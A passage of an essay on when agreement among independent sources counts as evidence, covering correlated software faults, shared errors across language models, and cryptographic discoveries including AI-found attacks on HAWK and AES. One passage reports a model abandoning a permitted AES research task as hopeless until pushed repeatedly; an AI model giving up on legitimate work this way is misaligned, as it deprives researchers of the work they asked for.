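Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but all the programs had to compare numbers to a limited precision, so the two methods gave different answers in borderline cases.

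Another fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer checked only one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

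Knight and Leveson attributed the two faults above to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and they did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults they examined. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so the faults did not come from one university's teaching. The program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software shared several faults with other programs. When asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

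Programs could also fail together without sharing a fault. Many coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, that the same unusual inputs happened to trigger. Engineers who reach the same wrong conclusion may likewise have made different mistakes, so showing that their arguments differ does not establish independence.

### Difficulty as a common cause

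A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written entirely separately should be expected to fail on the same inputs. They treat writing a program as a random draw from the population of all programs that teams might write to a specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of that population that fails on x.

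A randomly drawn program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now let two teams work without any contact, which amounts to two separate draws. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even programs written in perfect isolation are independent only once the input is fixed. Difficulty is a common cause in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense.

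Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each of these, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. In fact both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times as many. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.5% to 50%.

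Adding more programs does not help in this example, because a single program fails on half of the hard inputs and so does a majority vote among any odd number of programs. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, adding programs would make the vote fail more often. If only 10% did, a vote among three would fail on 2.8% of the hard inputs, compared with 10% for a single program. Adding programs therefore helps only when a hard input misleads fewer than half of the programmers.

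A low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about two inputs in ten thousand, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen.

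The same reasoning applies to false beliefs. Take the ten engineers from earlier, who each endorse 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and suppose this time that they certainly have no common source. If every false claim is equally tempting, the likelihood ratio for ten endorsements is about 4,800. Now let half of all false claims be plausible enough to win over each engineer with probability 50%, and the other half with probability 10%. The average is still 30%, but the probability that all ten endorse a false claim is now

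0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.00049

and the likelihood ratio drops to about 58. That is still strong evidence, but ruling out copying has not restored the original figure.

### Making the difficulties differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team has to use a different programming language or a different way of testing, other inputs may become hard for it. Write θA for the difficulty of an input under method A and θB for its difficulty under method B. Then

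P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the following table, each program has a set of hard inputs that makes up 1% of all inputs, and it fails on half of that set. Only the overlap between the two sets changes.

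| Overlap between the hard inputs | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25% of inputs | 100 times as often |
| Half | 0.125% | 50 times as often |
| None | Never | Less often |

Each program is as reliable in the last row as in the first, so the whole improvement comes from the difference in methods. This makes Miller's condition of social diversity more precise, because a second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who finds different things difficult.

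In practice it is hard to know which teams will find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to expect some difference between any two teams' difficulties, which would make Eckhardt and Lee's model the most pessimistic case. But they see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's data. They obtained a negative value from another experiment, but it was rather contrived, since researchers had planted errors in the programs. If method B produces far worse programs than method A, a mixed pair may also fail more often than two programs written with method A.

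### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them with open exasperation in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Critics objected mainly to the method. Avizienis argued that N-version programming is a rigorous process with rules for isolating teams and documenting their work, and that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process". Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the technique, that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment. Their programs also failed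 less often than those in any UCLA experiment for which the critics had published failure rates. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson concede that he may have picked difficult inputs.

A second objection was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study in which six teams used six programming languages. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed the algorithms, which restricts diversity. The UCLA researchers had written that they overspecified part of it.

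The critics also reported that among 82 faults the UCLA teams removed before their programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. But independence concerns failures, and different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found no sign in the published papers that anyone at UCLA had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA study tested this by running about 920,000 inputs on twenty programs developed at four universities by a method close to UCLA's. The NASA group, which included Kelly, also rejected independence.

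Joseph's objection about voting is stronger. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong output only if a majority of the programs make similar errors, while Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority failed in any way. They replied that a system left without a majority has still failed, which is true for an aircraft in flight. But Joseph's distinction matters when agreement is used as evidence, because people who are wrong in different ways disagree, and an observer can see that there is a problem. The distinction had little effect in this experiment. The outcome was identical when the programs voted on each of the 241 yes-or-no results separately, as another critical paper had suggested.

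Neither side could show how much a stricter process would reduce coincident failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures are independent for only one problem, and said explicitly that this does not mean N-version programming doesn't work. They were concerned with systems such as airliner controls, for which the usual standard is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such levels.

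### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many engineers now ask language models to write code, review designs or explain standards. Two engineers who ask the same model a question share a source. If they ask different models, how much their agreement shows depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million further inputs. If the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

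Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen conditions. These depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the triangle has an obtuse angle. Using different agent systems did not reliably prevent shared failures. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Even so, a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million.

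In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Voting among three programs delivered 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent when the programs were drawn from the whole set, and 27% when all three came from a single model. Using a different model helped most, a different language helped a little, and a different prompt made almost no difference. No combination of two models did better than the best model alone.

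They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same cause. The programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it.

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to factual questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater on Colombian law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models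 was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on about 90%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98%.

Errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because the same events surprise every forecaster, but among human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

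It is unclear whether better models will be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but did not test the largest models available. The two measures differ. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. For two accurate models, these may be mostly questions with one very tempting wrong option, and some may be questions where the official answer is mistaken and the models are right.

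Many developers use one model to judge another's answers. Shared errors make the judging less reliable, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. An engineer who asks a second model to check the first one's advice can catch mistakes that the two don't share, but the second model's approval of a shared mistake will only make her more confident in it.

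## Cryptography: inventions made twice and attacks nobody found

Knight and Leveson could count their programmers' shared mistakes because they had a correct answer for every input. Cryptographers have no comparable way to check that a scheme is secure, since nobody can list every possible attack. Much of their confidence comes from many capable people having tried to break a scheme and failed. Cryptographers also sometimes invent the same scheme independently. The best-known case is public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic.

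### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ and in the universities

Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send an encrypted message first had to share a secret key with the recipient, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps another key that decrypts them.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea first. In a history he wrote in 1987, which GCHQ released ten years later, he traced the idea to an American report from the Second World War. The report proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the speaker would need no key. Ellis realised that the recipient of a written message might take part in the encryption too.

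| Date | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | James Ellis, GCHQ (secret) | An argument that encryption without a shared secret is possible, but no practical method |
| November 1973 | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ (secret) | A practical method based on the product of two prime numbers |
| January 1974 | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ (secret) | A different method, based on raising numbers to powers |
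| Autumn 1974 | Ralph Merkle, Berkeley | A way to agree on a key over an open line, with limited security |
| August 1976 | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ (secret) | A simpler method by which two people build a shared key |
| November 1976 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, Stanford | The general idea in print, with the same key exchange as Williamson's |
| 1977 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, MIT | Cocks's method in a slightly more general form, now called RSA |

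GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Historians must take the inventors' word that they had no contact in most double inventions, but here the dates and the secrecy provide most of the evidence. GCHQ could not have copied Cocks's method from academics, because none of them had it in 1973, and the academics could not read classified files. Someone might have leaked the idea, but the MIT group tried dozens of schemes that failed before they found RSA, which would be odd if they had heard of Cocks's solution. The evidence is weaker for Williamson's note of August 1976. Diffie and Hellman had presented their work at a conference in Sweden that June, so the dates do not rule out contact.

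The nine people in the table did not make nine separate discoveries. Cocks was solving a problem that Ellis had posed, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were solving one that Diffie and Hellman had posed. Two separate lines of work led to the method based on primes. Perhaps three led to the general idea, because Merkle had made his proposal before he knew of Diffie and Hellman.

### The RSA method with small numbers

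1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3.
2. The sender writes his message as a number, say 5. He raises it to the published exponent and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 5³ is 125, or 3 × 33 + 26, he sends 26.
3. The recipient raises 26 to a secret exponent, 7, and takes the remainder again. 26⁷ is 8,031,810,176, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original message.

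To find the secret exponent from the two primes, she multiplies (3 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 20, then chooses 7 because 3 × 7 is one more than 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same. Real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Cocks used the product as the public exponent, which would be 33 here, while RSA allows other choices, such as 3. In this example, the two exponents happen to give the same encrypted number for any message.

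### What the second invention supports

The double invention is evidence that the method works, but hardly anyone needs that evidence, because a short proof from eighteenth-century number theory shows that the recipient always gets the message back.

The double invention is better evidence that the method was within reach. If finding it had taken rare luck, two groups would probably not have found it within four years of each other. Both had learned the same number theory and could see that delivering keys was becoming a burden as computers spread. Common causes like these would weaken the agreement as evidence for most claims, but here they are part of the explanation, because an idea is within reach when many people have the knowledge and the motive to find it.

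But the method is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. Both groups made this assumption because mathematicians had worked on factoring for centuries without finding a fast method. If a fast method had existed that nobody knew about, Cocks would still have written the same note, and the MIT group would still have published the same paper. Their agreement is about equally probable whether factoring is hard or easy, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

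In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor the numbers RSA relies on. Nobody has yet built one large enough, but standards bodies have been preparing replacements, called post-quantum schemes, since the 2010s. Two groups had invented RSA independently, but that gave no protection against a kind of machine neither had in mind.

### What a failed search is worth

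Evidence that factoring is hard has to come from people who tried to do it and failed. Let the claim be that a scheme has no practical attack. If the claim is true, nobody will find one, so the silence has a probability of 1. Its likelihood ratio is therefore

1 / P(nobody finds an attack | an attack exists)

Suppose 20 experts examine a scheme, and each has a 20% chance of finding an attack if there is one. If their chances are independent, all 20 miss it with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of about 87 in favor of there being no attack. Now suppose that half of all possible attacks use mathematics that none of the 20 knows. The probability that all 20 miss an attack rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.012, or about 51%, and the ratio drops to about 2. Adding a thousand experts with the same training would leave it at about 2. This is the same problem as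 errors made separately on hard inputs, with attacks in place of inputs.

The lack of reported attacks on a cipher is also evidence of its security only if the people who might find an attack would report it. GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for almost 28 years. An intelligence agency that finds an attack on a rival's cipher has good reason to say nothing, so its silence is hardly evidence that the cipher is secure.

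### SIKE

SIKE, a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a key, came out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards, began reviewing it in 2017 as part of a public competition. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core.

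The scheme uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and maps from one curve to another. Each party's secret is a route through a vast network of these curves. Reviewers had closely studied the obvious attack, which is to search for the route, and their estimates of how much computation it takes still stand. But the exchange also requires each party to publish where their secret route sends certain points. Starting in 2017, Christophe Petit and others had shown that this extra information could be used to break some variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself.

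Castryck and Decru combined the extra information with a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem concerns more complicated objects than elliptic curves, and few of the people reviewing SIKE worked with it. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale in Bristol soon posted a closely related attack they had developed separately.

Many people had looked for a much faster way to search for the route, so the five years in which nobody broke the scheme were good evidence against one. But they were poor evidence against an attack through the published points, because researchers had already found partial attacks there and the decisive theorem came from a neighbouring subject.

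### HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that HAWK's developers included researchers at Leiden and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute. A language model found a serious attack on HAWK after the scheme had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third round of a later NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took the company's Claude Mythos Preview model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

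HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry of this grid, a way of mapping it onto itself, that nobody had exploited. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

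Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would lead to an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. They had identified the right question, but the lack of a reported answer is much weaker evidence than a record of failed attempts to find one. "Two years of review" measures how long the design was public, not how many people worked on this question or for how long. The researcher who supervised the model had no expertise in lattice cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work, so the attack was apparently not far out of reach.

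Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and made it work. If the second copy had deferred to the first, Anthropic might have ended the project with one more failed search for an attack to count as evidence that HAWK is secure.

Something similar nearly happened with AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, which NIST adopted in 2001. Researchers often study weakened versions of it. When Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best known attack against such versions, it gave up at first, writing that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it several times to keep trying, it found an attack on a version with seven of the ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still far from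 practical.

The reputation of AES was discouraging the search for attacks that was supposed to test it. A reputation can affect human researchers in the same way, since few people spend a year attacking a cipher that everyone believes is unbreakable. When that happens, more years without a reported attack add little evidence that the cipher is secure, because fewer people are really looking for one.

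### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a problem in logic. A formula consists of conditions that each name three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which soon become too many to try as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

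Researchers had found algorithms much faster than trying every choice. The best took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ. But 1.31ⁿ is about 2^(0.39n), and that exponent is still a fixed fraction of n, so these algorithms were compatible with the hypothesis. Refuting it would require an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n.

In the course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) gives the usual argument from silence. More than fifty years of effort on SAT, the general version of the problem, had barely improved on brute force, so it seemed reasonable to conjecture that no great improvement was possible. People working on many other problems were also testing the hypothesis, whether or not they meant to. It implies that those problems are hard too, including that of finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network,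 so a fast enough algorithm for any of them would have refuted it.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent is at most a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm that achieves the published bound uses exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in any computer's memory.

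How much the long failure to find a faster algorithm shows therefore depends on the claim. It was strong evidence that no one could solve large 3-SAT problems quickly in practice, and the refutation has barely weakened it. But the hypothesis covers every possible algorithm, including those, like the one that refuted it, that only help on inputs too large to write down. Programmers who had spent decades running 3-SAT software could never have found that algorithm by experiment, so their failures were almost no evidence about whether it existed. Only theorists could have found it, and they had mostly been improving a few families of methods.

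Some of them had been suitably cautious. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger form of the hypothesis, although he did not expect anyone to disprove it soon.

Researchers had also proved dozens of results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". Side by side, these might have looked like many separate findings that computation has firm limits, but they all depended on one unproved premise. When the hypothesis was proved false, their conclusions all lost that support on the same day. As Fortnow points out, the problems may still be hard, because a false premise does not make the conclusion false.

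### When a computer has checked the proof

Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". One good reason for his confidence was that OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean passes every step to a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check therefore doesn't rely on an expert reader, who might skip a tedious passage or trust a famous author.

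When a long proof has no such check, most people rely on agreement. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding several celebrated results in his own field. For these, he writes, one has to trust the authors and "others who hopefully have read the paper". If most of those others also trusted someone else, hundreds of mathematicians may accept a theorem that only a handful have checked.

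By Goldman's inequality, a machine check makes further endorsements nearly redundant. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, another expert's approval adds evidence only if she might have noticed an error that the kernel cannot detect, and there are almost no such errors in the logical steps. A theorem can therefore be established before any group of people is in a position to agree about it. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), appeared a day after OpenAI's with its own Lean proof, and the archive that hosts it lists human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

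People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that judging the formulation often takes human experts. Szeider checked the Lean statement for OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's separate version also helps, since two teams are less likely to misstate the theorem in the same way. But both used Lean, so a bug in its kernel could affect both.

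Working attacks have a similar advantage. Green notes that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is far too slow to run. The model found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### Two companies and an undisclosed weakness

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses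 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the two companies had "independently discovered" the weaknesses. The companies themselves said "separately", which is a weaker claim, and did not say whether they had found the same weakness. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI "largely reproduced" it in November. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a widely used kind of public-key encryption that does not depend on factoring.

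"Reproduced" could mean that OpenAI's researchers found the flaw without knowing of Anthropic's work, that they found it after hearing only that a flaw existed, or that they saw the method and checked it. Each would make it more probable that the flaw is real. How much more depends on whether OpenAI's team would have caught a mistake by Anthropic's. If both companies' models tend to make the same errors, OpenAI's confirmation adds little evidence, and an outsider who has seen neither method cannot tell whether the models share errors in this way.

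Outside confirmation has the same limitation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calling the discovery "new" and "valid". The centre is part of GCHQ, which has mathematicians who could check it. But Whitehouse said the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not describe any check of its own. His word is strong evidence if the centre tested the attack, but if it passed on the NSA's assessment, he was repeating a source.

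*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects remarks from several well-known engineers who pointed to elliptic curves before the New York Times did. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred an attack on 256-bit curves from the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to remove. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Because the three drew on different evidence, it is less likely that any of them had simply misunderstood. But all of that evidence may trace back to the same disclosure to the US government, and their agreement cannot make that disclosure more reliable.

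The companies' behaviour is more informative than the number of people repeating the news. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They would be much less likely to take on that expense if they doubted their findings.

As with public-key cryptography, a second discovery is evidence about what other people can find. If OpenAI's researchers worked with no hint, other laboratories with similar models could probably find the weakness too. If they had heard that a flaw existed, the hint may have mattered a great deal, given how quickly Anthropic's model gave up on AES on the assumption that there was nothing to find. But everyone now has that hint from the joint statement. Either way, other laboratories have a better chance of finding the weakness than they had in October, and they may not announce what they find.

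Nobody outside a small circle can say whether the two companies were the first to find the weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them, and GCHQ's history is a good reason not to treat the NSA's silence as an answer. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that further work require security clearances and give the agency a first look at the results. Under such rules, a year in which American laboratories published no new attacks would be very weak evidence that their models had stopped finding them.

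## Password rules that organisations adopted and later dropped

For about thirty years, large organisations trusted two password rules that hardly anyone had tested, whereas cryptographers trust a cipher partly because people have tried to break it. The first rule, forced expiry, makes users choose a new password at fixed intervals, often every 90 days. The second, a composition rule, makes them mix upper- and lower-case letters, digits and symbols. Government agencies, universities and companies adopted these rules, mostly without consulting one another. In 2017 NIST, which had done much to spread them, advised against both, and in 2025 it prohibited them.

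### What the early guidance assumed

The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985), often called the Green Book, advised people who ran computers holding classified information. Brand and Makey argued that the longer a password is in use, the more likely someone is to learn it without its owner noticing. Changing it periodically shuts out an undetected thief. They recommended a maximum lifetime of one year, or less where there were known threats, and left the exact figure to local security staff.

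They also wanted the computer to make up the passwords. In their procedure, the system displays a new password and the user types it twice to confirm. A thief who knows the old password therefore learns nothing about the new one. Later organisations still made passwords expire but let users choose their own, which removed this protection.

Brand and Makey also linked a password's lifetime to the risk of guessing, but expiry does little against an attacker who keeps guessing. Suppose there are a million possible passwords and he can try 1,000 a month. His chance of finding the password within a year is 1.2% if it never changes, and 1.19% if it changes every month and he has to start again each time. Expiry matters more when the attacker has the password, or has stolen a file of hashes, the scrambled values that a system stores in place of passwords. In the 1980s he might have needed months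 to work out a password from its hash, and by then it could have expired.

The body now called NIST issued a federal password standard the same year that gave changing passwords every six months as an example. A U.S. Air Force password manual cites the Green Book, and an article in the magazine ACM Queue traces many current rules to it.

### Burr's appendix

In December 2003 the White House budget office told federal agencies to grade the security of their online transactions. It also asked NIST for technical guidance, as a NIST (2004) bulletin explains. In response, Bill Burr, Donna Dodson and Timothy Polk wrote NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (SP 800-63). Its list of corrections dates the first version to June 2004, though newspapers date it to 2003. In the eight-page Appendix A, Burr estimated how hard it is to guess a password.

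To do this well, he needed to know what passwords people choose. In *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017), Robert McMillan of the Wall Street Journal reports that Burr asked NIST's administrators to let him see the passwords on their network, and they refused. "They were appalled I even asked," Burr said. He was under pressure to publish quickly, so he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s. McMillan does not name it, though the Green Book would fit the description.

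Burr took his starting figures from experiments that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text. He measured difficulty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. He counted 4 bits for the first character of a password, 2 for each of the next seven, and less for later ones. He added 6 bits for a composition rule and up to 6 for a check against a dictionary of common passwords. An eight-character password got 18 bits without these rules and 30 with both.

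Burr's 6 bits for composition were a guess. He wrote in the appendix that there was little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules, and he called his method a "very rough rule of thumb". He also foresaw the main problem, but his warning had far less influence than the rule. He expected users to satisfy composition rules in "the simplest and most predictable manner", with a capital at the start, a symbol at the end, or a dollar sign for the letter s. If rules made passwords look too random, he expected people to write them down and stick them to their monitors.

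Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, attributes the 90-day rule to this appendix, but the appendix contains no such rule. In one of Burr's examples, passwords change every two years, and in another, every ten. An organisation could still derive a 90-day limit from his arithmetic. At the guideline's lowest level of security, an attacker may have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing a particular user's password during its lifetime. An eight-character password with a composition rule but no dictionary check has 24 bits of entropy, so the system may allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, wrong guesses over the password's lifetime.

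California State University San Marcos lists settings that "Meet NIST Level 1". The first combines a password of this kind with a 90-day lifetime and a 25-minute lock after three failed logins. An attacker who never stopped trying would get 15,552 guesses in 90 days, just under the limit. The second doubles both the lifetime and the lock, so it allows the same number of guesses. Someone seems to have calculated these lifetimes from Burr's formula. Without the 6 bits the formula adds for composition, the limit would have been 256 guesses.

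### From a few documents to thousands of policies

Most organisations didn't do even this much arithmetic. In May 2017 the California Department of Technology told state agencies, in *Does Your Agency Implement Forced Password Changes?*, that expiry after 30 to 90 days met the state's standards. It justified this by saying that California had adopted federal standards and that these "and many others", including the international standard ISO 27002, recommended a change at least every 90 days. This is an argument from agreement among standards. Every agency that followed the guidance then added to the apparent consensus, much as Goldman's guru gains followers.

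Auditors made the agreement even less informative. The payment card industry's security standard long required companies that handle card data to change passwords every 90 days. An auditor can see within a minute whether a system enforces this rule, but would need far longer to find out whether the system keeps attackers out. A security manager who drops the rule has to defend that decision to the auditor, and again after any break-in, while keeping it only annoys users.

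Suppose, with invented figures, that under this pressure 98% of organisations adopt a rule if it works and 95% adopt it if it doesn't. Each adoption has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so it is almost no evidence that the rule works. A refusal has a ratio of 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so it takes about 30 adoptions to outweigh one refusal. If 950 out of 1,000 organisations have the rule, their near-unanimity is evidence against it, because about 980 would have adopted a rule that worked. An observer therefore learns most from the organisations that refused and from their reasons.

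### Which websites had strict rules

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, compared the password policies of 75 websites. The two Microsoft researchers included some of the busiest sites on the internet, less busy ones, banks and brokerages, universities and government agencies. Where they could, they opened an account to see what the site would accept. They measured strictness in bits:

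minimum length × log₂(size of the smallest character set allowed)

A site that accepts six-digit passwords scores 6 × log₂10, or 19.9 bits. A site that requires eight characters, including uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, scores 8 × log₂62, or 47.6 bits. The measure reflects the burden on users better than their security, since even a 52-bit policy allows obvious variations on "password".

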